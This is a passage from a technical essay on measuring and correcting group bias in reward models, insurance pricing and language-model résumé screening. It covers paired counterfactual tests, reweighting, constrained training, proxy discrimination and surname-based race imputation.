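Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide data on both quantities in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They took prompts that differed only in race or gender, had a language model answer each one, and used Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, to score every answer under both versions of its prompt.

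| | Race (white minus black) | Gender (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference for an identical answer | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Answers written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Second row minus third row | 0.178 | 0.291 |

The average difference of about 0.24 has no effect on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers only within a prompt. It would matter to a developer who filtered data from many prompts with a single reward threshold. The last row shows that the reward model favours answers tailored to the group in the prompt. This preference does affect GRPO, which therefore trains the policy to answer the groups differently.

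Positive and negative paired differences also cancel out in the average. For race, the average absolute difference was 0.508, about twice the signed average. A reward model could therefore have an average paired difference of zero and still score the two members of many pairs differently.

Neither formula covers the annotators' own attributes. If men and women choose differently, their choices shape the reward model. Detecting this requires records of who made each choice, because editing the text can't reveal it.

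### What makes a pair valid

The two texts must differ only in the attribute and the grammar that goes with it. Demir and colleagues swap words by fixed rules, which turn "she" into "he" and leave phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. The rules don't change names, and they also swap words that refer to other people in the text.

The attribute must also be irrelevant to the task. Of Demir and colleagues' 2,582 pairs, 1,737, such as requests for cooking instructions, should get the same answer in both versions. Another 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, need different answers. For the remaining 466, including requests for advice before a blind date, either approach is acceptable. Forcing equal rewards on the 379 would make the answers worse. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that sorting pairs into these categories requires moral as well as factual judgment.

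Finally, both versions must read equally well. If one is a clumsy translation, a lower reward may reflect the clumsiness.

Human choices can help identify which features to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models' scores, counts a feature as a potential bias only if the model's preference contradicts the human one and a counterfactual test in both directions supports the explanation.

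Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, object to attribute-swapping tests in general, because users rarely state their group and people from different groups ask different questions. A model can have a paired difference of zero and still serve one group's questions less well than another's.

### A proposed procedure for weighting comparisons

The following procedure carries minimum-relative-entropy reweighting over to reward models. It is a proposal, and nobody seems to have published a test of it.

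1. Build valid pairs for each subject area and set some aside for testing.
2. Fit the reward model without weights and calculate its average paired difference, S̄, on the other pairs.
3. For each training comparison i, estimate g_i, the rate at which S̄ would change if the comparison's weight w_i rose.
4. Require the predicted difference after reweighting, S̄ + Σ_i (w_i − 1)g_i, to be zero, and find the weights with the smallest KL divergence that satisfy this.
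5. Refit the reward model from the same starting point, multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight.
6. Measure the paired differences again and repeat steps 3 to 5 if they are still too large.
7. Test the final model on the pairs set aside, without weights.

The constraint in step 4 fixes a weighted average of g, so the solution is an exponential tilt, w_i = exp(−ηg_i)/Z. Each subject area gets its own constraint and multiplier because differences in opposite directions could otherwise cancel across subject areas. The final test uses no weights because the deployed model will score texts without reweighting.

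In the dialect example, suppose that 1,000 comparisons are each between two versions of the same answer, and the favoured dialect wins 550. Weighting its wins by 0.909 and its losses by 1.111 makes the weighted totals equal, and the refitted paired difference is exactly zero. The effective sample size is 99% of the actual one.

Real comparisons are harder to balance because the two answers usually differ in content as well. The g_i are then only local estimates, and the pricing theorem's guarantee applies to the predicted difference, not to the refitted model's actual difference. The data may also contain too few relevant comparisons to reweight, for example if hardly any answers use a dialect.

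### Evidence from related methods

Reweighting comparisons changes reward models in practice. Byrd and Lipton found that weights can lose their effect on a neural network over long training, but reward models often train for only a pass or two. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned weights for 155,577 human comparisons to improve a small reward model on science, mathematics and coding questions. Its loss on new questions fell by 15%, to 0.578, so the unweighted loss was about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer a 50% chance. Driss and colleagues calculate how each weight affects the final model by differentiating through the training run. Their target can be any differentiable function of the model's parameters, so it could be a squared paired difference.

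The closest test of the proposed procedure targeted a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each of 74,508 comparisons affected the model's losses on the RM-Bench benchmark, and solved for weights that would shift those losses. They minimised the squared change in the weights instead of KL divergence, which allowed negative weights that a tilt cannot produce. About 5% of comparisons received a negative weight, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

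After refitting, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the right answer did, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Refitting also severely reduced accuracy on the stylistically easy version of sensitive-sounding questions that a model ought to answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced this drop largely to training comparisons in which people had rejected a short refusal. The preferred answer in those comparisons is the longer one, so correcting for length also weakens the training signal against refusing. A protected attribute could be entangled with useful training signals in the same way. The proposed procedure would therefore need extra constraints to preserve accuracy on important types of question, much as the mean constraint preserves expected claims.

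When the relevant comparisons are missing, adding data is simpler than reweighting. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, made three extra copies of each comparison and put randomly chosen phrases such as "I am a woman." before the two answers, leaving the human choice unchanged. Preferences between the gender phrases fell close to zero, with little loss of accuracy. Part of the improvement carried over to racial phrases that were not used in training. For explicit cues, this is a better starting point than reweighting, because it creates balanced comparisons instead of relying on those already in the data.

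### Constraining the training instead

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put the fairness requirement into the training itself. Their method, FARO, is the nearest tested alternative aimed at protected attributes. It minimises the Bradley-Terry loss L subject to limits C on the differences between groups:

min_φ max_{λ≥0} L(φ) + λ · C(φ)

Here φ stands for the reward model's parameters, and each multiplier in λ sets the penalty for breaking one limit. The algorithm trains the model with fixed penalties, raises the penalties for any limits the model breaks, and repeats. To save computation, it compares each group only with a reference group, which takes 16 limits instead of 72 when there are nine groups.

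All three of FARO's criteria use p, the probability that the model gives to the answer people actually chose.

- Demographic parity requires the average of p to be the same in every group.
- Equalised odds requires this separately for comparisons that the model ranks correctly and for those it ranks wrongly.
- Counterfactual fairness requires it separately for each value of a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

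These criteria are defined differently from the usual ones with the same names. Equalised odds normally conditions on the true outcome, but here it conditions on the model's own success. Counterfactual fairness normally concerns what would happen if a person's attribute were different, but this version never changes anyone's attribute. Demographic parity here measures how well the model predicts each group's choices, which is not the same as insensitivity. If two groups of users both choose the favoured dialect 55% of the time, p has the same average in both groups and the parity gap is zero, but the paired difference is still 0.20.

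Constrained training is similar to reweighting. If a group makes up a share s of the data, a penalty λ on its average p multiplies the training gradient of each of its comparisons by 1 − λp/s. This gives less weight to a group whose choices the model predicts too well, and the reduction is largest for comparisons where the model is already confident. Unlike a tilt's weights, these weights change as the model learns.

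Choi and colleagues first tested the method on an ordinary classification task with no reward model, predicting employment from American census records in the ACSEmployment dataset. The parity gap fell from 0.037 to 0.007, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.877 to 0.889. The original gap was uncertain, with a reported spread of ±0.026.

The language-model experiments used PRISM for training and BBQ for testing. PRISM is a set of human comparisons that records the participants' backgrounds, and BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. The results below are for these questions and the parity criterion.

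| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 63.91 | 63.20 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 42.14 | 46.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 58.97 | 59.18 |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy, but only Gemma's fell by half. The models are small by current standards. More importantly, the "before" columns describe the original language models. There is no reward model trained on PRISM without the constraints to compare against, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraints rather than the extra training.

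### How a policy magnifies reward differences

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, π_ref. The policy π maximises

E_π[r(c,a)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

and the solution is

π(a|c) = π_ref(a|c) · exp(r(c,a)/β) / Z(c)

This is also a tilt, with the reward in place of Φ and −1/β in place of η. It multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

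At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e², or about 7.4. If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, the policy now writes the favoured one 88% of the time. The difference of 0.20 in the dialect example multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. If people chose the favoured dialect in 55% of comparisons, a policy that started with equal odds would use it 98% of the time.

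Whether a paired difference is small enough depends on β. At β = 0.05, the difference must be below 0.005 to change the odds by less than 10%. A reward model that passes a test with a looser tolerance could still produce a policy with a strong preference.

### Does a fair reward make a fair policy?

Choi and colleagues give two theoretical results about policies. One is a bound on how far group disparities, Δ, can grow during training:

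Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π_ref) + √(2 KL(π‖π_ref))

The added term reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 0.5 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative beyond this point. Choosing the best of ten answers, as Choi and colleagues do in a test of toxicity, can move a policy by 1.4 nats. The bound also holds equally for fair and unfair rewards.

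The other result is a theorem that the policy from a FARO reward is at least as fair as the policy from an unconstrained reward, apart from a small error. The proof starts from the fact that larger reward differences lead to larger differences in the policy's probabilities, and infers from it that a smaller disparity in the reward must mean a smaller disparity in the policy. That inference is invalid because the two disparities measure different things.

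A small example contradicts the theorem. Each prompt has two possible answers, one full and one cautious. Group A supplies 90% of the comparisons and chooses the full answer 80% of the time. Group B supplies the other 10% and chooses it 40% of the time. With β = 1 and an original model that gives each answer half the time, the policy's probabilities equal the Bradley-Terry ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
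|---|---|---|---|
| Average p, unconstrained reward | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Average p, reward with exact parity | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Full answers from the unconstrained policy | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Full answers from the parity policy | 62% | 13% | 49 points |

Group B's members disagree more, so an accurate model predicts their choices with less confidence. Parity requires more confident predictions for group B and less confident ones for group A. Most of the adjustment falls on group B because it is small and errors there add little to the total loss. The policy then gives group B even fewer full answers. Disparity also increases when measured as the difference in how often each group gets the answer it usually prefers, from 20 points to 24.

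Choi and colleagues' benchmarks don't test the theorem either, because they use the reward model to score fixed options or choose among ten samples, not to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

### Measured bias in reward models

Estimates of attribute-linked bias in existing reward models depend heavily on the test texts. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared 17 reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. They translated 1,843 benchmark examples with rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. On the translated versions, the models agreed with the human choices 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 gave higher rewards to the mainstream versions of answers, even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a policy trained on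 these rewards would learn to answer such prompts in White Mainstream English.

The pattern mostly disappeared on 2,365 human-written pairs, where six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. Reward models are poorly suited to these texts, which were mainly social media posts without prompts. But reviewers had given some of the rule-based translations only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may partly have been penalising awkward English. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the difference in rewards, because both answers in each comparison had gone through the same translation.

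The direction of bias can also vary with the training data. Kumar and colleagues trained a reward model on legal advice from Reddit and found that it scored an answer beginning "I am a woman." above the same answer beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the start of the worse answer reduced accuracy by as much as 18 points. Models trained on Reddit data also tended to score "I am black." above "I am white.", while models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers tended to do the reverse.

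Different base models had different preferences before this training and similar ones afterwards, which suggests that the comparisons were the source. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) instead traces differences in reward models' values to the language models they started from. Those differences persisted when the training comparisons were the same. The two findings concern different kinds of bias, so both can be true. Reweighting might still offset a bias from pretraining, but the weights would have to unbalance the comparisons in the direction opposite to that bias.

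Differences in average scores are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues treated eight academic fields as social groups and found significant differences in average reward between them in all eight models they tested. But each field had its own prompts, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't put rewards for different prompts on a common scale. They also concluded that better reward models are fairer, based on the largest difference divided by the model's average reward. That ratio can't support the conclusion, because adding a constant to every reward would change it without affecting any comparison between responses. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) avoids this problem by counting correct answers on BBQ. For one reward model, accuracy in the nationality category ranged from 33% on questions about Asian people to 55% on those about Italians. The differences across the demographic groups in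 all categories were statistically significant.

In image generation, optimising for reward can turn such preferences into large changes in the output. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted images of people of different races to raise the images' reward, using prompts that didn't mention race. After optimisation with either of two reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled as White more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black people. Optimising with another model, PickScore, increased the rate of sexualised images by 19% on average for women and 7% for men.

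Demir and colleagues observed a similar process in text. They started with a language model whose answers to the paired prompts earned almost the same rewards, and trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The answers became more helpful overall, but the gap between the two groups' rewards grew. The most successful of their four remedies changes the policy's training and leaves the reward model unchanged. It takes the answers written for one group, swaps the demographic words, and scores them under the other group's prompt, alongside the answers written for that group. Training then penalises any difference between the two average rewards. This slowed the growth of bias and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but none of the four remedies restored the even treatment the model had started with.

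## What proxy variables do to the guarantee

Minimum-relative-entropy reweighting guarantees that a score has zero sensitivity to the protected attribute in the reweighted population. How much protection this gives depends on whether the model behind the score includes that attribute and on how closely the permitted features track it.

### Blind models pass automatically

Suppose an insurer with the fictitious portfolio never records D and fits the blind model h = 0.5 + 0.16x. The model has no slope in D, so it meets the insensitivity requirement with every weight equal to 1 and a KL divergence of 0, but its group gap is still 0.192.

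A competitor fits the aware model, 0.5 + 0.1x + 0.1d, and charges each postcode the model's average prediction there. Its prices are also 0.66 and 0.34, so customers could not tell the two companies apart, but it fails because its sensitivity is 0.06 in postcode +1 and −0.06 in postcode −1. A rule that required zero sensitivity without requiring an aware model would therefore favour the company that had collected less information.

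Tests with paired texts have a similar weakness. If two versions of a résumé differ only in the applicant's name, a reward model that ignores names gives both the same score. It may still infer ethnicity from the applicant's college, which is the same in both versions.

The pricing theorem doesn't cover these inferences, which Miao and Pesenti leave to future research. Scaling D by 1+ε doesn't change the permitted features or anyone's rank on D, so it doesn't change the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables depend on each other. In the fictitious portfolio, everyone's postcode stays the same, so group +1 still lives mostly in postcode +1.

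### How much of the group gap remains

If an insurer with an aware model drops the mean constraint, reweighting removes the 0.072 of the group gap that comes from proxy inference. The other 0.12 remains, because postcode has its own effect and the groups live in different postcodes. With the mean constraint, the whole 0.192 gap remains, even though the sensitivity is zero in the reweighted population.

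The split depends on the strength of the proxy. Let r be the correlation between postcode and group, which is 0.6 in the portfolio. The gap under the blind score is

0.2r + 0.2r²

The term 0.2r is the postcode's own contribution, and 0.2r² comes from proxy inference. The second term contains r² because the correlation determines both how well postcode predicts D and how often each group receives the resulting surcharge. Proxy inference therefore adds little when the proxy is weak. At r = 0.1, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.002. They are equal at r = 1, so proxy inference never accounts for more than half of the gap in this portfolio. It could account for more than half if D had a larger effect on claims than postcode does.

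### Near-perfect proxies

A stronger proxy leaves more inference to remove and fewer people to provide the evidence. The table varies the share of each postcode that belongs to its larger group and keeps the rest of the portfolio the same.

| Share of larger group | Weights (larger, smaller group) | Effective sample size | Gap, blind score | Gap after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
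| 80% | 0.625 and 2.5 | 64% | 0.192 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.556 and 5 | 36% | 0.288 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.505 and 50 | 4% | 0.388 | 0.196 |
| 100% | no solution | – | 0.40 | – |

At 99%, reweighting should lower the score in postcode +1 from 0.698 to 0.60. But with 1,000 residents and the claim rate estimated separately for each group, the standard error of the new score is about 0.08, nearly as large as the correction.

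At 100%, where no weighting can balance the groups, the insurer can't estimate the effect of D from the data either. Everyone in postcode +1 belongs to group +1 and claims at a rate of 0.70, while everyone in postcode −1 belongs to group −1 and claims at 0.30. Three formulas fit these rates equally well: 0.5 + 0.1x + 0.1d, 0.5 + 0.2d and 0.5 + 0.2x. Under the first two, the constraint has no solution. The third has no slope in D, so it passes without reweighting and keeps the full gap of 0.40. Whether the insurer passes therefore depends on which of the three formulas its software returns.

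Few single features identify a group this well, but several moderate ones together can. Suppose each feature matches a person's group 80% of the time, as the postcode flag does, and the features are independent within each group. Balancing the groups at every combination of features reduces the effective sample size to 64% with one feature, 29% with two, 11% with three and 1.1% with five. A person whose five features all point to group +1 has a 99.9% probability of belonging to it. This problem is therefore likely in models with many inputs, especially text models.

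### A definition of proxy discrimination

Lindholm and colleagues define proxy discrimination without using derivatives. They treat a pricing method as a function π(x,P), which takes a customer's permitted features x and the portfolio's distribution P and returns a price. The method avoids proxy discrimination if

π(x,P) = π(x,Q)

for any two portfolios P and Q that have the same claim distribution for each combination of x and d, the same group shares and the same distribution of permitted features. The portfolios may differ only in how X and D go together.

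A second portfolio could have the same claim rates as the fictitious one, but with each group spread evenly over the two postcodes. The blind price in postcode +1 would then fall from 0.66 to 0.60, although each type of customer has the same risk in both portfolios. Blind pricing therefore fails the test, and so does reweighting with the mean constraint, because it reproduces the blind price. The discrimination-free price passes because it is 0.60 in both portfolios.

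Lindholm and colleagues say that proxy discrimination is material in a portfolio if making X and D independent would change the price for some customers. For the blind price with only two groups, the two necessary conditions for proxy inference are also sufficient if both hold for some of the same customers. Lindholm and colleagues suggest motor insurance with detailed driving data as an example of a portfolio that doesn't meet these conditions. If those data make gender unnecessary for predicting claims, the aware and blind prices are the same, however well the data reveal a driver's gender.

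The definition applies to the method of setting prices, so a price list that looks discriminatory can still pass. An insurer that copied the prices 0.66 and 0.34 from a competitor and never recalculated them would pass, because its prices wouldn't depend on its own portfolio. The zero-sensitivity score of 0.768 in the earlier logistic example also passes, because it doesn't depend on who lives where.

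### Removing proxy inference and equalising averages are different aims

Lindholm and colleagues compare their definition with three common group-fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires prices to be independent of D. Equalised odds requires prices to be independent of D among people with the same claims. Predictive parity requires claims to be independent of D among people who pay the same price.

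One of their examples violates all three without any material proxy discrimination. The expected claim equals a person's age, and gender affects only how widely claims vary around it. The best price is therefore the person's age, whether or not the insurer knows their gender. Women are 35 on average and men 45. Because men tend to be older, they pay 10 more on average, and on average they pay more than women with the same claims. Among people who pay the same price, men's claims vary more than women's.

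A different example has demographic parity and material proxy discrimination. Two permitted features, X₁ and X₂, and the protected attribute D are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 2 and covariances of 1. The aware price is 2X₁ − 3D. The best guess of D from the features is (X₁ + X₂)/3, so the blind price is

2X₁ − (X₁ + X₂) = X₁ − X₂

This price is independent of D. But X₂ has no effect on claims once X₁ and D are known, and it enters the price only because it helps to guess D. The discrimination-free price, 2X₁, removes that inference but creates a group gap, because people with D = d now pay d on average.

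Removing proxy inference can also widen an existing gap. In a health insurance example from the same paper, a person's expected cost is their age, plus 20 for women between 20 and 40 and minus 10 for men. The average ages are again 35 and 45. The group differences below are derived from the example's formulas, and the errors come from the paper's simulations.

| Price | Women's average minus men's | Mean squared error |
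|---|---|---|
| Aware | +12.5 | 100 |
| Blind | −3.2 | 197 |
| Discrimination-free | −6.8 | 218 |

Under the blind price, young customers pay for the pregnancy costs of the many women their age, and older customers benefit from the lower costs of the many men among them. This partly offsets the higher prices men pay for being older. Removing the inference about gender removes the offset, so the gap more than doubles. The price also predicts claims less accurately.

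### What equal averages would require

If an insurer in the fictitious portfolio charges s₊ in postcode +1 and s₋ in postcode −1, the group gap is

(0.8s₊ + 0.2s₋) − (0.2s₊ + 0.8s₋) = 0.6(s₊ − s₋)

As with the refitted classifier, the gap disappears only if the two prices are equal, which means ignoring postcode. Everyone would then pay 0.50, including the 40% of customers whose claim rate is 0.30.

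With more features, other solutions exist, such as X₁ − X₂ in the normal example. But a formula that equalises the averages in one portfolio generally won't do so in another. Lindholm and colleagues point out that each insurer would have to use the same features differently, which would be hard to explain to customers and perhaps impossible to regulate. Similarly, unless the discrimination-free price ignores X, it will depend on D in at least one portfolio.

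An insurer could keep using postcode if it also used D directly, which the law usually forbids. The price 0.5 + 0.1(x − 0.6d) has the same average in both groups, but within postcode +1, members of group +1 pay 0.54 and members of group −1 pay 0.66.

Lindholm and colleagues find the same conflict in optimal transport, a technique for changing one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. In the health insurance example, one version of the adjustment adds five years to each woman's age and subtracts five from each man's. A woman of 35 and a man of 45 then both count as 40, and prices based on adjusted age are independent of gender. These prices had a mean squared error of 163, lower than the blind price's 197. With the two groups' ages swapped, so that women were older on average, the error rose to 291, while the blind price's stayed at 197. In both cases, a man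 and a woman of the same real age can pay different prices.

### The dispute over the remaining 0.12

Suppose postcode +1 has more claims because its roads are busier. Anyone who lived there would claim more often, and an insurer that ignored this would make people on quieter roads pay for other people's accidents. The remaining gap of 0.12 would then be a legitimate difference in risk, like the one that makes life insurance more expensive for smokers.

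One objection to the gap is that group +1 may live near the busy roads because landlords or lenders kept its members out of other areas. Pricing by postcode would then pass that disadvantage on to them. This happens even if the insurer never guesses anyone's group, so removing proxy inference doesn't prevent it.

Both accounts fit the same table of claim rates, so those rates can't settle the dispute, and legal definitions don't settle it neatly either. Lindholm and colleagues note that common definitions of indirect discrimination seem to require both the use of a proxy and an adverse effect on a protected group, and may conflate the two. Removing proxy inference is enough if both are necessary, but if an adverse effect alone is sufficient, the insurer still has to justify using postcode. They also note that insurance regulation focuses more on how insurers set prices than on comparing outcomes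 between groups.

The postcode's "own effect" is also only the part that the recorded attribute doesn't explain. If D is sex, and postcode also carries information about ethnicity, an aware model with no data on ethnicity will assign some of ethnicity's effect to postcode. Reweighting for sex would then leave proxy inference about ethnicity in the supposedly legitimate 0.12.

Better prediction can make the dispute more pressing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) cites a study of credit markets by Fuster and colleagues, which found that more accurate machine-learning models can still increase disparities between racial groups, because the groups benefit unequally from the improvement.

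### Proxies in résumé screening

Language models that screen job applicants can pick up proxies from ordinary details. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a college alumni network to anonymised résumés of information technology workers. They chose historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) and predominantly White ones (Georgetown and Emory) of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The prompts described a job at Meta and told the models not to discriminate, but the four open models tested still favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. In this test and a related one that used names, the difference in interview rates reached 7.6 percentage points.

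A college can also signal prestige or region, so the preference alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. Karvonen and Marks provide stronger evidence by editing the models' internal activations. They used separate texts with explicit racial cues to find a direction in the activations that distinguishes Black from White people. While the model processed a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. This typically brought the bias below 2.5 points, even though the texts used to find the direction were not about colleges. If the preference had come only from prestige, the edit should have had little effect. The direction could still carry other information that correlates with race, but the result supports proxy inference more than an effect of the college itself.

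Anonymised résumés can still contain many such cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and created 4,000 versions with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups defined by ethnicity and gender. Language models guessed ethnicity and gender with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.91 and 1.00. The cues for gender combined much as the moderate proxies above do. With languages alone, one model's F1 score for gender was 0.47, the same as with no cues. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, then volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

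The cues also affected hiring decisions. Tan and colleagues asked 18 models to compare each version with the neutral résumé for the same job. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Résumés with cues for Chinese men usually ranked highest, and those with cues for Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. Some activities, such as a robotics club, could be relevant to a job, but the ranking was similar across types of occupation. In a smaller test that varied only the stated language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models.

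Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether removing languages would solve the problem. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. Every version listed English as the only language, and descriptions of community work and interests carried the cues to five ethnic and cultural backgrounds. On average, the models identified the background correctly 76% of the time. The rate was 100% with explicit cues, and with the faintest ones it ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

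But the models made almost no use of what they had inferred. When they scored résumés against a job description, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Under Lindholm and colleagues' definition, there was little proxy discrimination to remove, because the permitted features revealed D but the score barely varied with it. The shortlisting results are weaker evidence, because most models shortlisted every applicant and so could not show a difference.

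Chen and Xiao's results also show how a test can create an apparent bias. When models had to choose between a résumé with cues and the same résumé without the section on interests, they mostly picked whichever came first. Their choices implied that one group's selection rate was only 39% of the Anglo rate. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choices can't explain their comparison results. Their other test counted how often each group received the top score for a job, so it could turn very small differences in score into differences in shortlisting.

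The direction of bias isn't consistent across studies either. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on equally qualified applicants, using names or professional awards to signal race and gender. The models often chose one applicant when they should have declared the two equal, and in software engineering some favoured Black and female applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used pairs of résumés that differed only in name and found that racial bias changed direction between generations of models. Responding to a name is closer to using D directly than to inferring it from proxies, but the reversal suggests that a correction fitted to one model could be wrong for its successor.

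The wording of a résumé can also contain proxies. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and then anonymised. A simple word-based classifier could still detect gender, mainly from a small and stable set of words. For résumés written by the Qwen model, these included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented). Traces of ethnicity were weak.

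Reweighting is difficult because a whole résumé can identify an applicant's group almost perfectly. In Tan and colleagues' data, each set of cues was meant to represent one group, so the data may contain no one from another group with the same cues to reweight. Real résumés should overlap more, because people from different groups share hobbies and colleges. An employer could keep the weights moderate by balancing groups only within broad levels of qualification. But those weights would not stop a screening model from inferring an applicant's group if the rest of the text still identified it with certainty.

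## Guessed attributes and changed populations

The weights of 0.625 and 2.5 for postcode +1 are correct only if the insurer knows which group each resident belongs to, and only while 80% of the residents belong to group +1. Many firms never record the protected attribute and have to guess it, and the makeup of a postcode changes over time. The insurer's calculation still gives a sensitivity of zero when either problem is present.

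### How firms guess race from names and addresses

American lenders, regulators and researchers usually guess race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on who has a surname with figures on who lives in an area. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that a person with surname s in area g belongs to group r:

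P(r | s,g) = P(r|s) P(g|r) / Σ_k P(k|s) P(g|k)

P(g|r) is the share of group r that lives in area g, and the sum runs over all groups k. An extension called BIFSG adds a factor for first names. Both methods assume that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race.

Suppose 80% of people in each group of the fictitious portfolio have a surname typical of their group. For a resident of postcode +1 with a surname typical of group +1, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for group +1 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for group −1, so the probability of belonging to group +1 is 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%. If the surname is typical of group −1, both products are 0.16 and the probability is 50%.

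The US census publishes the surname tables that BISG needs only for common names and a few racial categories. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces these tables with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists would be misleading on their own, since the Asian list, for example, included "Lee", although most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black. The method therefore combines the lists with data on where each group lives. On American voter files, the resulting probabilities were about as accurate as those from BISG.

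Xin and colleagues compared BIFSG's most likely group with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. BIFSG's label was wrong for about 19% of them. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Self-reported race | Voters | Labelled correctly | Labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
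| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

Of the people labelled Black in the paper, 74% really are Black. The paper describes this figure as the accuracy for Black voters, but more than a third of Black voters received a different label. *STRATA* (2025) reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG on Florida voters and cites evidence that BISG often labels members of racial minorities as White if they live in affluent neighbourhoods.

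Surname changes at marriage are another source of error. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter files from six southern states and found that BIFSG correctly identified 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men. Many of the misclassified women had taken the surname of a husband of another race. Old voter files from North Carolina show women's previous surnames. Among Hispanic women there who lived with a man of another race and shared his surname after changing theirs, BIFSG correctly identified 10.9% from the new surname and 50.6% from the old one.

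### What wrong labels do to the correction

Suppose the insurer labels everyone by surname and 20% of the labels are wrong, with the same error rate whatever a person's group, postcode or claims. In postcode +1, 68% of residents are labelled +1. Of these, 94% belong to group +1, and the claim rate among everyone labelled +1 is 0.688. Only half of those labelled −1 belong to group −1, so the claim rate among them is 0.60, instead of the 0.50 for actual members of group −1.

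The tilt gives each label half the weight, which produces a score of 0.644, compared with 0.356 in postcode −1. With correct labels the scores would be 0.60 and 0.40, so the correction removes only 26% of the proxy inference.

The loss is this large because the errors weaken the correction in two ways. They shrink the difference in claim rates between the labelled groups from 0.20 to 0.088, and they reduce the weight moved from one label to the other to reach equal shares from 30% to 18%. In the fitted formula, the coefficient of the recorded attribute drops from 0.1 to 0.044 and the postcode coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.144.

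| Wrong labels | Score in postcode +1 | Proxy inference removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.616 | 73% |
| 10% | 0.628 | 53% |
| 20% | 0.644 | 26% |
| 30% | 0.653 | 11% |

Errors do more damage when the proxy is strong. If 99% of postcode +1 belonged to group +1 and the error rate were 5%, only one in six people labelled −1 in that postcode would really belong to group −1. The correction would then remove 14% of the proxy inference.

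Chasalow and colleagues derive the general rule for the first of the two losses. They assume that a name adds no information about the outcome once race and place are known. Under that assumption, labelling everyone with their most likely group shrinks the measured difference between two groups. The fraction lost is the share of people given the first label who are mislabelled, plus the same share for the second label. In postcode +1 those shares are 0.50 and 0.06, so a difference of 0.20 is measured as 0.088.

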